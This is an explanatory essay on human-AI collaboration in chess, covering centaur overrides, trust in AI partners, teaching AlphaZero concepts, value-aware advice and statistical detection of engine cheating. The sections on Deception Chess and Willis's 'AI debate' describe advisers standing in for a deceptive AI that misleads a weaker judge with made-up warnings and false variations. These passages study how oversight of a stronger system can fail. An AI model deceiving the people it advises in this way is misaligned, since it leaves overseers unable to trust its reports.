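| Overrides that are right | 60% | 20% |
| Average effect of one override | +0.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Average effect per game | +2 points | −6 points |

The player is equally good in both columns. Only the engine has improved, and as a result the player's overrides, which used to help, now do harm overall. The player may not notice, because one override in five still works and people remember those.

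The gain from rightly overriding the engine seldom equals the loss from wrongly overriding it. Against an opponent who also has an engine, a better move in a level position will usually still lead to a draw, while a mistake may lose the game. If a wrong override loses three times as much as a right one gains, the person has to be right more than 75% of the time to improve results on average.

Measuring how often a person is right to override the engine is also difficult. The engine's own evaluation can't be used, because it never rates an override above the engine's choice. A fair assessment needs a much deeper search or the results of many games. Without such an assessment, a centaur who can't tell good overrides from bad ones in advance should play the engine's move. The simulated managers ended up doing roughly this when the gap between the partners was large.

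### How people weigh an AI partner

Nobody has recorded how freestyle players decided when to trust their engines, but a small experiment studied a similar decision in hand-and-brain chess, where two partners share one side. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses the move. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) paired eight members of a chess club with Maia and let them choose their role on every turn.

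Maia played at a fixed rating of 1500, and the participants' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. The participants knew only that their partner was an AI. In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, co-author Kevin Yang explains that the researchers deliberately hid its strength. If the partner had been Stockfish, he writes, people would probably have let it name the piece almost every time. After some practice, each participant played one full game against a computer opponent near their own rating. The participants won five games and drew three.

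The researchers analyzed 381 decisions, excluding opening moves and positions where the choice no longer mattered. The participants chose to play hand 192 times and brain 189 times, and they switched roles on about 35% of turns. In interviews, they said they let the AI name the piece when they had many options or no plan, and named it themselves when a valuable piece was in danger or they feared a blunder. These habits are reasonable, but they depend on how difficult the position feels rather than on whether the AI is likely to handle it better.

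The participants' trust in Maia averaged 2.87 on a scale that went up to 6. It was low among beginners and advanced players alike, even though a player rated 400 should accept nearly everything a partner rated 1500 suggests, while a player rated 2200 has good reason to doubt it. Winners rated their trust at 3.53 and those who drew at 1.77, though everyone had the same partner, so people seem to have judged Maia partly by how the game went. Some took a surprising move as a sign of deeper insight, and others were annoyed that it had spoiled their plan.

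Moves were slightly worse on turns when participants switched roles, losing about 43 centipawns on average compared with 33 on other turns. Switching may have distracted them. But Nargund and colleagues found that people switched more often in critical positions, where mistakes are more likely anyway, so the position may explain the difference. One game from each of eight people isn't enough data to separate these explanations. We also can't infer from the study how a team with a superhuman engine would behave, since Maia makes human-like mistakes and the stronger participants were right to watch for them.

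## Whether a weaker player can understand and check an engine's advice

A player who can't tell when overriding the engine is a good idea does best to play its move, but then has to handle the resulting position. The player may also want to understand why the move is good, or to notice when it isn't. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A beginner can copy a brilliant sacrifice without knowing how to continue, and a strong player can follow an adviser's whole argument without seeing that it is wrong.

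Chess researchers have rarely studied explanation. Of the 84 lines of research that Ciancarini and Pareschi sorted, nine dealt with it and only six evaluated whether explanations were correct or useful. The evidence on understanding an engine's advice comes mainly from four grandmasters, and the evidence on following it comes mainly from 20 club players. The evidence on noticing bad advice comes from two informal games and an online exercise.

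### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so its network may contain ideas that people have never had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas and teach them to some of the world's best players.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept, such as having more space, corresponds to a set of weights on those numbers, so that the weighted sum shows how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights for an unknown concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines from the same search. They looked for weights v that satisfy

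v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every step, where z is the list of numbers for the position at that step. For plans that prevent something from happening, they reversed the inequality. Many sets of weights can meet these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most weights to zero. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had picked up late in its training.

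The method worked well on concepts people already have names for. When the researchers strengthened one of these concepts inside the network, AlphaZero got better at puzzles on that theme, so the weights had captured something that affects its moves.

The researchers filtered out useless candidate concepts in two steps. The first step tested whether a student, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero, could learn each concept. The student initially agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. It trained on some of those positions and then tried new ones, and the researchers compared it with a student that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

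The second step tested for novelty. The researchers ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from AlphaZero's positions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both steps. A concept can pass this test even if parts of it are familiar, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the concepts' moves also occur in human play.

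Four grandmasters then took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first solved four puzzles on each of three or four of the concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and main lines of calculation, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
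|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together that comes to 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards.

In one of the first puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the square it would retreat to. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained that the provoked pawn move spoils one of Black's plans and gives White a target. In one line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because that pawn has moved. This grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept and two of the four new ones.

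Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before studying the concept, but missed its move in a new position afterwards. The grandmaster rejected a slow pawn advance because of a rook move that AlphaZero rated as harmless.

### What four grandmasters can show

All four grandmasters improved, but there would be a 1 in 16 chance of that even if studying had no effect and each was equally likely to do better or worse the second time. The bigger problem is that the study had no control group to rule out other explanations. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for quiet moves that break the usual rules, without learning any particular concept.

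The researchers dealt with this problem for the student network by training another copy on random AlphaZero positions. They could have done the same with people by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions between the two tests. If those grandmasters had improved as much as the others, the concepts would not explain the improvement.

The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because in the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different move. Nobody tested whether they still knew the concepts months later or won more games because of them.

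The grandmasters' comments are arguably better evidence of understanding than their scores. A grandmaster who can explain what the provoked pawn move changes has understood something about it, even if they get the next puzzle wrong. But they gave these explanations after seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and they are some of the strongest players alive. Filtering for teachable concepts also makes the result look more general than it is. Some of the discarded candidates may have been ideas that AlphaZero relies on but a weaker player can't learn, though many were probably not real concepts, since a set of weights can fit one position by accident.

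### When the engine's evaluation doesn't hold for the player

Club players often see that an engine gives them a comfortable advantage and lose anyway. The evaluation assumes that both sides play the engine's best moves, so it may be of little use to someone who can't find them.

*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* attempts to measure this. For each half-move in the engine's main line, Barthelemy took the gap in evaluation between the best and second-best moves and estimated the chance that a player would pick the best one:

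p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / threshold))

The threshold stands for the player's skill. Based on earlier research, Barthelemy set it at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. The entropy of a line of eight half-moves is then

S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈)

The measure ranges from 0, when every move is obvious, to 8, when every move is as uncertain as a coin toss. Barthelemy treated 4, equivalent to 16 equally likely outcomes, as about the most that people can handle. Beginners averaged between 6 and 7 throughout the game, while experts began at around 4 and soon dropped below it.

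For a line in which the gap is the same at every step, the formula gives these chances of finding all eight half-moves, including the opponent's:

| | Every gap is 50 centipawns | Every gap is 10 centipawns |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2% | 0.6% |
| Intermediate | 8% | 0.8% |
| Expert | 95% | 8% |

About 64% of the positions in the study were within one pawn of equality, and experts' entropy peaked in this range. For beginners and intermediate players, entropy was also often high when one side was several pawns ahead. Barthelemy concludes that engines should show players how difficult the recommended line is as well as who stands better.

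That advice is sensible, but entropy is a poor warning of danger. It is highest when the two best moves are almost equally good, and choosing the second-best then loses almost nothing. A player who misses the best move by 10 centipawns eight times in a row has lost less than a pawn. A position is far more dangerous when only one quiet move keeps the advantage and every natural move throws it away. The formula rates such a position as easy because it is based on the assumption that people notice large gaps. Barthelemy also calculated the entropies from the engine's evaluations and didn't test whether players went wrong where entropy was high.

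### Recommending a move the player can follow up

A more useful measure would combine how likely a player is to make a mistake with how much the mistake would reduce the player's expected result. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) built an adviser on this principle in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. It recommends the move with the best expected result for the player it is advising, given how that player will probably continue.

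Suppose a player has two candidate moves. The sharp move is better if the player finds the right follow-up, but much worse otherwise. The solid move leads to a smaller advantage that is hard to spoil.

| | Sharp move | Solid move |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score with the right follow-up | 80% | 60% |
| Expected score with a wrong follow-up | 20% | 50% |
| Club player's chance of finding the follow-up | 30% | 70% |
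| **Club player's expected score** | **38%** | **57%** |
| Grandmaster's chance of finding the follow-up | 90% | 90% |
| **Grandmaster's expected score** | **74%** | **59%** |

Stockfish would recommend the sharp move to both players, since 80% is more than 60%. That is bad advice for the club player, because the move lowers their expected score by 19 points.

The adviser also has to decide when to speak up, because it may intervene only a limited number of times. For each position it calculates

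benefit = expected score after the recommended move − expected score if the player chooses

Both terms assume that the player continues at their normal level afterwards. The adviser intervenes where the benefit is largest. This is the best possible policy for one intervention per game if the model of the player is accurate. It is an approximation when there are more, because each later intervention changes how the game continues.

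### Models of human moves

To calculate the benefit, the adviser needs to predict what people will play. The best-known programs for this are the Maia networks, which served as the human-like partner in the centaur simulations and the hand-and-brain experiment. The original Maia used a separate network for each rating band. The current version, Maia-3, is a single network that uses both players' ratings and the last eight positions.

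Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested how well Maia-3 predicts strong players' moves. Its top prediction was correct about 62 or 63% of the time for players with Lichess ratings between 2500 and 2800. The move played was among its top 16 predictions 99.9% of the time.

Maia predicts moves without searching ahead, so it can fail to predict moves that a strong player finds by calculating. Carlson had Stockfish evaluate Maia-3's 16 candidate moves and trained a small network to adjust the predictions. In blitz games by players rated above 3000 on Lichess, where ratings run higher than FIDE's, this raised the share of correct predictions from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was largest where a tactic refuted Maia-3's first choice and the player avoided that move.

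The gain was tiny below 2800, but the experiment can't show how much calculation matters to weaker players. Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations for all the games only above 2800, and most of the games below it were blitz games without evaluations.

### Advice tested in simulation and on club players

Narayanan and colleagues trained a model of human play on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games. From the position and the player's rating, it predicts the next move and the result of the game. They simulated a single intervention at 100,000 random positions for each of five rating levels. Simulated players rated 800 scored over 2 percentage points more with the value-aware move than with Stockfish's, while at 2400 the difference was about 0.3 points.

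When the adviser could intervene repeatedly, whether value-aware advice worked better than Stockfish's moves depended on how often it intervened. For players rated 800, value-aware advice was better even when it replaced up to half of their moves. For players rated 2400, it was better only up to about 5% of moves, and Stockfish's moves gave better results beyond that. This is probably because a player who receives Stockfish's help on most moves no longer continues like a human.

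The simulation favours the value-aware adviser, because the same model chose the moves and simulated the players who had to follow them up. If the model is wrong about people, the simulation is wrong in the same way. The researchers therefore recruited 20 players through chess clubs, with standardised ratings from 800 to 2400, and had them play 600 games.

Each participant received 30 positions in which a move had just been made for them. The move was Stockfish's choice in ten positions, the value-aware choice in ten and a typical human move in ten. Participants then played on at blitz speed against the model of human play. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the value-aware move than after either alternative, and at the lowest level its advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 35 percentage points. At the highest level, results after these two moves did not differ.

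These effects are far larger than a player could expect in an ordinary game, because the researchers picked positions where their model predicted a gain of at least 20 points over both alternatives. On random positions, the predicted gain over Stockfish was so small that detecting it would have taken tens of thousands of games.

The model had predicted the same 20-point gain for the strongest participants, but they handled Stockfish's positions much better than predicted, possibly because such models leave out calculation. The weakest participants handled these positions worse than predicted. An adviser that misjudges a player's strength could therefore steer a capable player away from the best moves for no benefit.

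The experiment tested only whether people could continue after a recommended move. They could not reject the move, and nobody asked whether they understood it. Value-aware advice might make checking harder. If a club player checked the solid move in the example with Stockfish, it would be marked as a mistake, just as a bad move from a careless or dishonest adviser would be. A player who always receives the solid move also gets no practice at the sharp one. Narayanan and colleagues leave the effect on learning to future research.

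### Two games with dishonest advisers

People usually assume that an engine's advice is meant to help. In late 2023 Zane, a member of the AI safety forum LessWrong, organised chess games to imitate a researcher who needs help from an AI system that knows more but may be lying. A weak player faced a computer opponent with advice from three stronger human players. One adviser was honest, and the other two were trying to trick the player into losing. The player and the advisers discussed the moves in a chat.

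*Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which Alex, with an estimated rating of 800 to 900, played a Chess.com bot that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Alex's advisers were rated about 1500 to 1600. Alex won in about two and a half hours. By the rating formula, a player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of 9%, so the advice probably helped, though all these ratings are rough guesses.

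Alex was much worse at judging the advisers. After the game he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars, who went by Aphyer, was the honest adviser. Aphyer had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray Alex later, but the bot collapsed first.

On move 21 Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, but made up a warning that the queen might get trapped to keep Alex from playing it. Alex believed Aphyer and played a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's lie had kept Alex from following Zane's mistaken advice. Near the end Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but everyone found this too suspicious to accept.

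Alex concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to work out who was lying. He avoided risky positions and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. He found it much easier to recognise a good move among the suggestions than to think of one himself, but doubted that this would hold with a larger gap in skill.

In the second game the player, Max, was new to chess and the advisers were rated around 1900 on Chess.com. Max lost, and his decisive mistake was capturing a rook with his knight, which let White take his queen. One of the liars had suggested the capture, while the honest adviser had insisted that it was a terrible blunder. Max was short of time and had been struggling with chess notation all game. Afterwards he identified both liars correctly, although he hadn't realised during the game that there were two.

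So the player who knew whom to distrust still lost, and the other won despite trusting the wrong person. Two games can't show how often either happens, and neither player played the same bot without advisers for comparison. Zane later wrote that the project never got beyond these two games.

### Judging an argument between two advisers

In November 2023 Richard Willis posted a related exercise, *AI debate*, on LessWrong. He wrote the parts of two imaginary AI advisers, one truthful and one deceptive, that recommended different moves in the same position. Readers had to decide which adviser to believe without using an engine.

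In the first position, the advisers exchanged prepared arguments. Three readers, rated from about 1450 on Chess.com to 2100 on the American scale, explained their choices, and all three preferred the deceptive adviser's move. The weakest had first leaned towards the truthful adviser, but lost confidence because the supporting line was too long to verify. They said they could not spot hidden traps once a line went three or more moves deep. However, Willis admitted that the two moves were close in strength, which made the position a poor test.

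In the second position, one move gave White an advantage of about two pawns and the other left White about two pawns behind. The same reader, now able to question both advisers, did so at length but chose the losing move with 75% confidence. The reader had asked mostly about replies that already seemed dangerous. The deceptive adviser had used a false variation to dismiss the pawn capture that refuted the move, and the reader never asked the truthful adviser about that capture. Even with an engine's help afterwards, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning six moves later.

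Willis's rules probably made this harder than necessary. In the second position, each adviser answered only the reader's questions and couldn't respond to the other's claims, so the truthful one had no chance to point out the false variation.

*Chess as a testing grounds for the oracle approach to AI safety* (Miller, 2021) had proposed a more demanding experiment. Some chess programs would learn to help the player and others to give deceptively bad advice, and the player wouldn't know which kind they were consulting. The programs would be vastly stronger than the player, whereas Zane's advisers were only somewhat stronger and made mistakes. A reader of Zane's report suggested replacing all the people with language models that had access to engines of different strengths, much as AI researchers use weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

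*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) studied an AI adviser for Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and alliances, and found that even novices didn't follow its advice blindly. But the advice was honest, so the result shows that novices are cautious without showing that they can tell good advice from bad.

### Short forcing lines and long-term judgements

A weaker player can check an engine's recommendation most easily when it leads to a short series of forced moves. If the opponent has only one legal reply to each move, a four-move combination has a single line, and the player can see whether it ends in checkmate or wins a piece. The lines multiply when the opponent has several reasonable replies each time, as in opening preparation, and the player has to find a good answer in every line.

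Showing that a move is bad can take much less work than showing that it is good, because one strong reply is enough. An honest second adviser can therefore be very valuable. Max could have confirmed the warning about his knight by looking one move ahead, if he had taken the time. One reply was also enough in Willis's second position, but its consequences were too many moves ahead for the reader to judge, so the reader would have had to decide whether to trust the truthful adviser's warning without being able to check it.

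Claims about long-term advantages are even harder to check. When an adviser recommends a move because it gains space or restricts a bishop, the player may not be able to look far enough ahead to see whether the claim is true. Zane noticed in the second game that the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two with Max and fell back on general ideas. The honest adviser then had trouble making a better case than the liars. Willis had the same difficulty because specific sequences of moves overwhelmed the readers, and both advisers could appeal to general principles equally well.

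Stronger players can check more of an engine's advice. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could follow long lines and explain what a quiet bishop move achieved, but a club player could not have done so from the same material. Even the grandmasters called some of the positions very complicated. A player who doubts an engine's move can also let it search for longer or consult a different engine, but is then still relying on a machine's evaluation.

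A player can also check the advice without understanding it, by having the advisers play the position out against each other, several times if necessary, and seeing who wins. Zane's rules excluded this because the games were meant to represent decisions that people can't try out first.

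## How statistics detect hidden engine help

The ban on engine help in tournament games is hard to enforce because organisers can't watch everybody all the time, but the moves stay on record. If a player suddenly chooses moves much as an engine would, a statistician can work out how unusual that is for someone with that rating. It is harder to work out from this how likely it is that the player cheated.

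### Forty matches in 46 moves

In autumn 2006 Vladimir Kramnik and Veselin Topalov played a match to reunite two rival world titles. Topalov's team accused Kramnik of consulting an engine on trips to his private bathroom, and Kramnik forfeited the fifth game in protest. Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, then issued a press release, published in ChessBase's *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9* (2006), listing how often Kramnik's moves after the opening matched the first choice of the engine Fritz 9. Danailov gave the match rate as 87% in game two (40 of 46 moves) and 78% for five games.

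Some of Danailov's arithmetic was wrong. He counted 46 moves after the opening in game three, which lasted only 38 moves. More seriously, he didn't show how often a world-class player would agree with Fritz in those positions without help. He also didn't say how long Fritz had spent on each move, which affects what it chooses.

Ken Regan repeated the analysis in *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess* (2006). He found a match rate for game two that was nearly as high, at 85%, but judged that 25 of the 46 moves were basically forced. If there is only one way to recapture a piece, for example, a club player and an engine will both find it. Assuming Kramnik matched all 25 forced moves, he matched about 14 of the other 21. A player with an even chance of matching each of those would do at least that well about one time in ten. In game three, Topalov matched Fritz more often than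 Kramnik did.

Buczyna (2006) reported in an email to Regan, *Rybka Game 2 done*, that 30 of Kramnik's last 32 moves in game two matched another engine, Rybka. He thought the rate was still very high after removing forced moves and ties. But Regan counted only 11 of the 32 moves as unforced, and in five of those Rybka rated several moves as equally good. That leaves about six real decisions, too few for a high match rate to prove much. Regan concluded that there was no conclusive statistical evidence of cheating, but added that this did not prove Kramnik innocent.

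Honest players vary a great deal in how often they choose the engine's move. When Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at a tournament in Montreal in 1979, Tal had the highest match rate of all the players, at 61.6%, and Karpov had the lowest, at 49.9%, according to *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013). Much of the difference came from the positions they reached. Regan estimates that a player rated 2700 would match an engine 64% of the time in one set of tournament positions and less than 47% in another. That gap is larger than the one between typical players rated 2000 and 2800, who match 45.8% and 57.8% of the time. A rule that 70% agreement means cheating would therefore punish some players for having easy decisions.

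### From engine values to probabilities

A fair test has to predict how often an honest player would match the engine in the positions that came up. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) presents a model that does this. An engine first evaluates every reasonable legal move, up to 50 per position. For each move i, the model then takes the gap d_i, the number of pawns by which that move is worse than the best one. The model uses no other information about chess, not even where the pieces stand.

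Two numbers describe the player. Sensitivity, s, reflects how well the player notices small differences between moves, and a lower value is better. Consistency, c, reflects how reliably the player avoids big mistakes, and a higher value is better. The model turns the gaps into probabilities with

p_i = p_1^exp((d_i / s)^c), where p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … = 1

Here p_1 is the chance of playing the best move. A move with a bigger gap gets a smaller probability, because the formula raises p_1, which is less than 1, to a bigger power. A computer finds the value of p_1 that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Regan and Haworth wrote the formula in two steps and numbered the best move 0, but it is the same as the one-line version in *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017) and *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024).

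Suppose a position has three legal moves, with gaps of 0, 0.10 and 0.50 pawns, and the player has s = 0.10 and c = 0.5. For the second move, (0.10/0.10)^0.5 is 1, so the power is e^1, or 2.72. For the third, (0.50/0.10)^0.5 is 2.24, so the power is e^2.24, or about 9.4. The three probabilities add up to 1 when p_1 is about 0.66. The second move's probability is then 0.66^2.72, or 0.32, and the third's is 0.02.

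These values of s and c are close to what Regan and Haworth found for players rated 2400. Their values for stronger and weaker players give different probabilities in the same position:

| Player's rating | s | c | Best move | 0.10 pawns worse | 0.50 pawns worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| About 2400 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 66% | 32% | 2% |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 60% | 32% | 8% |

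The player rated 1600 finds the best move almost as often as the one rated 2700, but is about ten times as likely to make the half-pawn mistake. This is why Regan tests the average size of a player's errors as well as how often the player's moves match the engine's.

A more common model makes each probability a multiple of p_1 instead of a power of it. With s = 0.10 and c = 0.5, that model gives 68%, 25% and 7%. Regan reports that it badly underestimates how often people play the second- and third-best moves, while the version with powers underestimates this only slightly.

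The model shrinks the gaps in lopsided positions before putting them into the formula, much as Regan did in his study of computer-assisted freestyle teams. Even a small advantage requires some shrinking. Regan and Haworth left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

### From probabilities to a z-score

Adding up p_1 over all of a player's positions gives the number of matches to expect from an honest player with that rating. The z-score measures how far the real number lies above it, in standard deviations:

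z = (actual matches − expected matches) / √(sum of p_1 × (1 − p_1))

Suppose a player faces 200 positions and has a 55% chance of matching the engine in each. The expected number of matches is 110, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 7. A player who matches 138 times is 28 above expectation, which gives a z-score of about 4.

The formula also deals with the problem from 2006. If 100 of the positions are nearly forced, with a 90% chance of a match, and the other 100 are difficult, with a 20% chance, the expected number of matches is still 110. But the standard deviation falls to 5, because there is little doubt about the forced moves. The same 138 matches would then give a z-score of 5.6. A player gets hardly any credit for matching on forced moves, because the expected number already includes most of those matches.

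This calculation wrongly assumes that moves are independent, like separate rolls of a die, when successive moves often belong to one plan. Regan therefore lowers the z-scores by 10 to 15%. After this correction, a player in the first example would need about 142 matches, rather than 138, to reach a z-score of 4. The z-scores below include the correction.

### Checking the test on honest players

The probabilities are useful only if real players behave as the model predicts. Regan and Haworth checked this with groups of players rated close to round numbers from 1600 to 2700. For the 2700 group in 2006–2009, the model predicted a match rate of 56.2%, and the actual rate was 56.3%. For the 1600 group, it predicted 44.0%, and the actual rate was 42.9%. The model overestimated the match rate in every group from that period except the strongest. Overestimating is the safer error because it makes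 an honest player look slightly less suspicious.

An accusation depends on extreme scores, so the test must be accurate there as well as on average. If honest players reach a z-score of 4 ten times as often as the bell curve predicts, the test will flag ten times too many of them. The 2011 paper did not address this problem. Regan has since retrained the model on in-person games from 2010 to 2019. He checks the scores in millions of trials on randomly assembled sets of games, mostly sets of 4, 9 or 16, which he calls "Frankenstein players". He calls a test "safe" if honest players get high scores no more often than the bell curve predicts.

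The model can also work in reverse, estimating a player's rating from the moves. It finds the s and c that best fit the moves and converts them into a rating on the Elo scale. This intrinsic performance rating is based on the quality of the moves, not on results. For Montreal 1979, Regan gives Karpov 2625, plus or minus 155, and Tal 2730, plus or minus 185. Their official ratings, 2705 and 2615, put them in the opposite order, but the margins are too wide to say who played better.

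An intrinsic rating of 3000 is weaker evidence than a z-score of 4, though it makes a better headline. Regan told Goldowsky, in *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, that the intrinsic rating "does not have forensic standing". An honest player can get a very high intrinsic rating by chance over a few moves. The z-score accounts for the number of moves, so the same quality of play produces a lower score in a shorter sample.

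### Three uses for a score

Regan proposed three uses for the z-score to FIDE in 2013. He suggested a threshold of 3 for prompting arbiters to watch a player more closely during an event, and for supporting other evidence, such as suspicious behaviour. For the score to count as evidence on its own, he wanted it to be above 5, though he was willing to consider 4.75 or 4.5.

To explain why the bar should be so high, *Littlewood's Law* (2013) converts each score into waiting time. A popular weekly collection of tournament games then covered about 1,000 performances (one player's games in one event) a week. If everyone were honest, high scores would still turn up:

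| z-score | Chance for one honest performance | Expected about once every |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 5 days |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 7 months |
| 4.5 | 1 in 300,000 | 6 years |
| 4.75 | 1 in 1 million | 20 years |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 60 to 70 years |

More recently, Regan has estimated that notable events produce about 100,000 performances a year. That would shorten the expected wait for a score of 5 from an honest player to about 35 years.

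For quick checks during a tournament, he uses a simpler index based on matches and average error, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. It turns amber at 65, orange at 70 and red at 75, or 3, 4 and 5 standard deviations above the average. The index doesn't account for how difficult the positions were, so a red result is a reason to run the full test but doesn't prove cheating.

The z-score at which a statistical result counts as supporting evidence has fallen since 2013. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) gives 2.50 as enough under FIDE's rules if there is also evidence from the playing hall. About one honest performance in 161 scores that high, so the case must rest mainly on the other evidence.

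### Why a score of 4 is not proof of guilt

A z-score of 4 means that an honest player would do so well about once in 31,600 performances. A tribunal needs a different probability, the chance that a player with that score is honest. Oxera's *Computer move?*, an economic consultancy's critique of the test, confuses the two when it describes a score of 4.5 as a 1 in 300,000 probability that the player made the moves without assistance.

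The probability that a high-scoring player cheated also depends on the base rate, the share of players in the tested group who cheat. Suppose that one in 10,000 performances at in-person tournaments involves cheating, and that every cheat scores at least 4. Then 100,000 performances would include ten by cheats, and about three of the 99,990 honest performances would also reach 4 by luck. A player with such a score would therefore have a 76% chance of being guilty (10 out of roughly 13), and nearly one in four accusations would be false.

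Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, puts the base rate at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 for in-person chess and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 online. His 2024 lectures give a slightly wider range online, down to 1 in 200. The same score therefore means different things in different settings. It also matters how many cheats reach the threshold:

| Base rate | z of 4, if every cheat reaches it | z of 4, if one cheat in ten does | z of 5, if one cheat in ten does |
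|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 76% | 24% | 97.2% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 86% | 39% | 98.6% |
| 1 in 200 | 99.4% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 99.8% | 98% | 99.99% |

Each percentage is the probability that a player with that score or higher is guilty. Regan considers 99.5% a sensible target for the final decision. At ten cases a year, that would mean one wrong decision every 20 years. With a cheating rate of 1 in 10,000, and if every cheat reached the threshold, reaching 99.5% would take a score of about 4.9, very close to the 5 he recommends.

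Regan argues that the share of cheats who reach the threshold doesn't affect the odds that a high scorer cheated, because a test that catches only a tenth of cheats will also give honest players a tenth as many high scores. That is true of a test that gives everybody lower scores. But if honest players' scores follow the bell curve, about one honest performance in 31,600 reaches a score of 4 however many cheats the test misses, and the lower percentages in the third column are the right ones.

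The base rates are also Regan's own estimates, and nobody can count the people who get away with cheating. If the true rate in person were 1 in 1,000, and every cheat reached a score of 4, the probability that a player with that score cheated would be 97% instead of 76%. Two officials who accept the same statistics can therefore still disagree about a player if they disagree about how common cheating is.

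### How the player came to be tested

Officials rarely test players at random. They test someone who did surprisingly well, and somebody always does. *Littlewood's Law* compares this to spilling a bag of 100 marbles and picking up the shiniest. That marble will probably be brighter than 99% of all marbles, because it was chosen from 100. In an open tournament with 500 honest players, about ten will have z-scores above 2 by chance, and their opponents are likely to notice.

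The base-rate calculation already accounts for the number of players if the rate covers everyone officials could have tested. Officials who divide the odds by 10,000 because cheating is rare, and then again by the number of players, would be counting much the same thing twice. It is also a mistake to pick out a player for brilliant moves and then treat the suspicion and the statistical score as separate evidence.

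A suspicion that has nothing to do with the moves is much more valuable. Regan discusses a player who wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29, a 1 in 2,000 result. If ten honest players a year dress like that, one of them will reach such a score about once in 200 years. But an official who keeps a list of ten such habits will find a false match about every 20 years. Green sneakers would be even rarer, but choosing a player because of them would be arbitrary, since they have nothing to do with cheating.

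Online platforms also record clicks, changes of window and the time spent on each move. If these data produce a z-score that is independent of the one for move quality, an investigator can combine the two by adding them and dividing by √2, so two scores of 3.5 make 4.95. But speed and accuracy are not fully independent, because a player who knows the opening well will play both fast and accurately.

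Combining the scores of different players is riskier. Regan gives the example of three players in a 500-player open who each score 3.54. By the same method their combined score is 6.13, with odds in the billions, and he considers it practically certain that somebody cheated, though he can't say who. But those odds apply only to three players chosen in advance. The chance that at least three of 500 honest players reach 3.54 is about 1 in 6,500. That is still strong evidence of cheating at the event, but with 200 such events a year, it would happen by luck about once every 30 years.

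### Players who are better than their ratings

The test compares players' performance with their official ratings, so rapid improvement can look like cheating. A twelve-year-old may improve by hundreds of points before the rating catches up. The problem became much worse during the pandemic, when official ratings stopped changing while children kept studying and playing online.

Suppose a junior is rated 2000 but plays at 2300 strength. By Regan's figures, the typical match rate rises from 45.8% to 50.3% between those levels. Over 200 moves, that is nine extra matches, which adds about 1.3 to the z-score. This makes a score of 4 about a hundred times more likely, roughly 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 31,600. Large opens have many such juniors, so the bell curve would badly underestimate the number of false alarms.

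More games make this problem worse. Quadrupling the number of moves quadruples the extra matches but only doubles the standard deviation. After 3,200 moves, or roughly 140 games, the same honest junior would have an expected z-score of about 5. The longer record only makes the error in the rating more obvious, although more data normally makes a statistical test more trustworthy. Regan warns against applying his formulas to the hundreds of games that some people play in weekly online events.

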